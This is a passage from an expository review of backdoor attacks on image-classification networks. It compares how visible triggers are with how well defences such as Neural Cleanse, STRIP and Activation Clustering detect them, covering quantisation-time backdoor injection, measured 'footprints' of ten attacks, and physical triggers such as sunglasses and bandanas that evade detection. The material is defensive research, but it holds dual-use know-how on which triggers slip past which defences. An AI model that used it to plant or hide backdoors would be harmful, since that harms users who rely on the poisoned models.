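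Oddly, detection failed completely at 8 bits but partly worked at 4, where the rounding is coarser. The software may be the reason. Neural Cleanse needs gradients to search for a trigger, and *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools do not directly support computing them for quantised models. Pandey and Ye ran a true 8-bit model but only simulated the 4-bit one, using ordinary full-precision arithmetic. If so, detection failed at 8 bits because quantisation stopped the defence from working properly, not because rounding hid the backdoor.

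A developer who has the full-precision model can search it for backdoors first, but that would not be enough by itself. Some backdoors stay dormant until someone compresses the model, and an attacker can also plant a new one when the weights are rounded. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* describes the second kind of attack, in which the attacker chooses whether to round each weight up or down so that the rounding errors together create a backdoor. The paper suggests comparing the weights before and after to see whether the differences look like ordinary rounding.

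### Measuring ten attacks in pixels, features and weights

Testing whether faint triggers are also hard for machines to detect requires measuring both properties for the same attacks. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) did this for ten attacks on four datasets. They measured how much each trigger changes the pixels, how far apart the network's features are for triggered and clean images, and how strongly the backdoor depends on a few conspicuous parts of the network. They call these differences footprints.

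The table gives some of their pixel scores for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Higher PSNR and SSIM, and lower L∞ and LPIPS, mean a smaller change.

| Trigger | L∞ | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (fewer shades) | 0.02 | 40.6 dB | 0.983 | 0.002 |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.19 | 33.3 dB | 0.981 | 0.014 |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.88 | 26.0 dB | 0.981 | 0.015 |
| Blended picture | 0.20 | 20.0 dB | 0.697 | 0.203 |
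| Narcissus, in training | 0.06 | 24.2 dB | 0.861 | 0.113 |
| Narcissus, at test time | 0.19 | 15.0 dB | 0.615 | 0.428 |

SSIM and LPIPS give the solid patch and the warp nearly the same scores, but people in Nguyen and Tran's study noticed the patch far more often. The scores and the study used different images, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason not to treat a good similarity score as proof that people will miss a trigger.

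Tajalli and colleagues compared the three kinds of footprint by ranking the attacks on every measure and averaging the ranks, on a scale from 0 (smallest footprint) to 1 (largest). The attacks included DFST, which changes the style of the whole picture, and DFBA, which plants a patch trigger by editing a finished model's weights.

| Attack | Pixels | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
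| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blended | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack was the least conspicuous in the pixels, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. Each did best on the property its designers had set out to hide. Grond was the most balanced across all three, but its attacker has to control the training.

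Narcissus has the largest pixel footprint in the table, mainly because its trigger is bold at test time, but its footprints inside the network are fairly small. A faint trigger therefore cannot explain why the detectors in Abad and colleagues' tests missed it.

### How strongly are the footprints related?

Tajalli and colleagues then calculated rank correlations between the measures across 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate. A negative correlation means that combinations scoring higher on one measure tend to score lower on the other.

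| Measures compared | Average within each dataset | All datasets together | 95% interval for all together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels with pixels | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Features with features | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weights with weights | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Pixels with features | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Pixels with weights | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
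| Features with weights | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

The intervals are wide because the 76 combinations are not independent. They come from only ten attacks, and each attack uses much the same trigger throughout. To allow for this, Tajalli and colleagues repeatedly drew ten attacks at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated the correlations each time.

The amount a trigger changes the pixels is therefore a poor guide to how visible the backdoor is inside the network. The paper's title suggests a stronger claim, that triggers with subtler pixel changes leave more obvious traces elsewhere. The negative correlation between pixels and weights is consistent with that claim, and it strengthened from −0.24 to −0.32 when the researchers left out attacks that had largely failed. But both intervals include zero, so ten attacks are not enough to establish a general trade-off.

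The total pixel change does have a strong negative correlation with TUP, a score that Tajalli and colleagues introduce in the same paper, with an interval from −0.80 to −0.47. TUP is based on the ratio of the trigger's effect on the backdoored network to its effect on a clean one, and gives more weight to the parts of the network that most influence the output. A faint trigger has little effect on a clean network, which tends to make the ratio large, so some of the correlation may come from how the score is defined. The result also fits Xu and colleagues' conjecture that a less visible trigger can make the backdoor more conspicuous inside the network.

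Tajalli and colleagues also compared the footprints with the results of ten defences on two datasets. Each type of defence tended to do better against attacks with a large footprint of the kind it looks for. For example, the results of defences that reconstruct a trigger were most closely related to the pixel measures, and the results of pruning to the weight measures. No single footprint predicted the results of all the defences.

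### Why a failed attack can look stealthy

A small footprint can also mean that the network never learned the backdoor. Such a network processes an image with the trigger like any other image, so its features look ordinary and no part of the network reacts strongly. A failed attack therefore appears well hidden by these measures.

For example, BppAttack on Imagenette succeeded 73.6% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%, and the largest change the trigger caused in any channel of the network's last convolutional layer was 59.2. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the largest change was 0.4, but the attack succeeded only 1% of the time. The trigger was the same in both cases, so its pixel scores were identical.

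The effect also appears when only the random start of training differs. Tajalli and colleagues trained the same WaNet attack on CIFAR-10 from five random starts. The attack success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two weaker backdoors had smaller footprints.

They therefore repeated their analysis without the weakest attacks. Requiring an attack success rate of at least 60% removed 15 of the 76 combinations, and requiring 80% removed 25. BppAttack still had the smallest footprint in the pixels, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the weights. But at the 80% limit, Adap-Patch and Grond each had only one combination left. The researchers trained both again, for a total of 15 runs each, and nearly all the runs succeeded. On two of the relevant measures, each attack always had a smaller footprint than 28 models with four other backdoors, but on another measure the results overlapped.

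A low attack success rate is evidence for a defence only if the attack worked before the defence was applied. If Narcissus succeeds about 1% of the time on ImageNet-1K with no defence, a 1% success rate with a defence does not show that the defence works.

### Sunglasses, tattoos and bandanas

If triggers defeated defences by being hard to see, an obvious trigger should be easy to catch. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) used everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, earrings and two temporary face tattoos. They labelled photographs of people wearing the trigger object with the target person's name.

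With 25% of the training data poisoned, attacks using six of the seven objects succeeded at least 98% of the time on VGG16, one of the three network designs. Attacks using earrings succeeded only 69% of the time. Face-recognition networks rely mainly on the centre of the face, and earrings hang beside it. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the tattoos were about as large. When the researchers edited the pictures, the success rate rose to 99% for earrings moved onto the face and fell from 99% to 81% for sunglasses moved off it. An object's visibility to people is therefore a poor guide to how well a network can learn it.

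They then tried four defences on the six successful objects. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse detected and the share of poisoned or triggered images that each of the other three found.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
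| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Wenger and colleagues offer explanations for some of these failures. In STRIP's blended images, a real object is harder to make out than a bright digital square. Activation Clustering had trouble because triggered and clean images activated many of the same neurons. The researchers suggest this overlap occurs because the network already has features for real objects.

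Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering probably also failed because the poisoning rate was high. The training set had about 428 clean photographs, or 43 per person. To poison 25% of the data, the attacker has to add about 143 photographs, all labelled with the target person's name. More than three-quarters of the photographs with that name are then poisoned, and both defences work best when poisoned images are a minority of their class. A digital sticker at the same rate might have defeated them too. This explanation does not apply in the same way to STRIP or Neural Cleanse, which do not examine the training set.

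The attack is in some respects less demanding than the 25% figure suggests. When the attacker could poison photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in a larger dataset, attacks using five of the six objects still succeeded at least 85% of the time. The attacker also did not need to photograph anyone wearing the object for the training set, because pasting sunglasses or a bandana into existing photographs created a backdoor that the real object activated.

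Sunglasses are visible, but few people would suspect that someone was wearing them to fool a computer, so they make a good trigger where guards are watching. The attack is easier to notice in the training data, because anyone who knows the people in the photographs could see that the names are wrong.

### Is a trigger that people miss harder for machines to handle?

The results for repair methods suggest that triggers people cannot see are not, as a rule, harder to remove than visible ones. The two attacks Dunnett and colleagues found hardest to remove were blending, which people in Nguyen and Tran's study spotted almost every time, and Li and colleagues' hidden-text attack, whose trigger is meant to be nearly invisible.

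Most repair methods did better against triggers that vary from image to image, such as those in WaNet and BppAttack, than against fixed ones. This does not show that faint triggers are easier to remove, because in three of the four attacks with varying triggers the attacker also controls the training, and several of the newer repair methods were designed for such triggers.

Making a trigger harder to see does help an attacker get past some defences. Neural Cleanse and STRIP, for instance, both have trouble with warps. But a bandana covering part of a person's face also got past both, even though it is easy to see. Neither the warp nor the bandana behaves like the small, fixed, high-contrast patches that these defences were built to find.

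Whether people can see a trigger does not determine whether a defence detects it. People compare a picture with what such pictures normally look like, while most defences examine the network's response, which is determined by training. A person may find nothing wrong with an image containing BppAttack's trigger, even though the trigger alters the network's response enough to change its classification. People see sunglasses at once, but the network's response to them may overlap with its response to ordinary faces.

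The comparisons so far can't isolate the effect of visibility, because the attacks differ in many other ways. A more direct experiment would use a single trigger, such as a blended picture, at several strengths, with the same network, dataset and poisoning rate. Researchers would keep only the models in which the attack worked about equally well, then test how often people spotted the trigger and how well the defences worked. If the defences did worse as the trigger became harder for people to spot, low visibility would be a likely cause.
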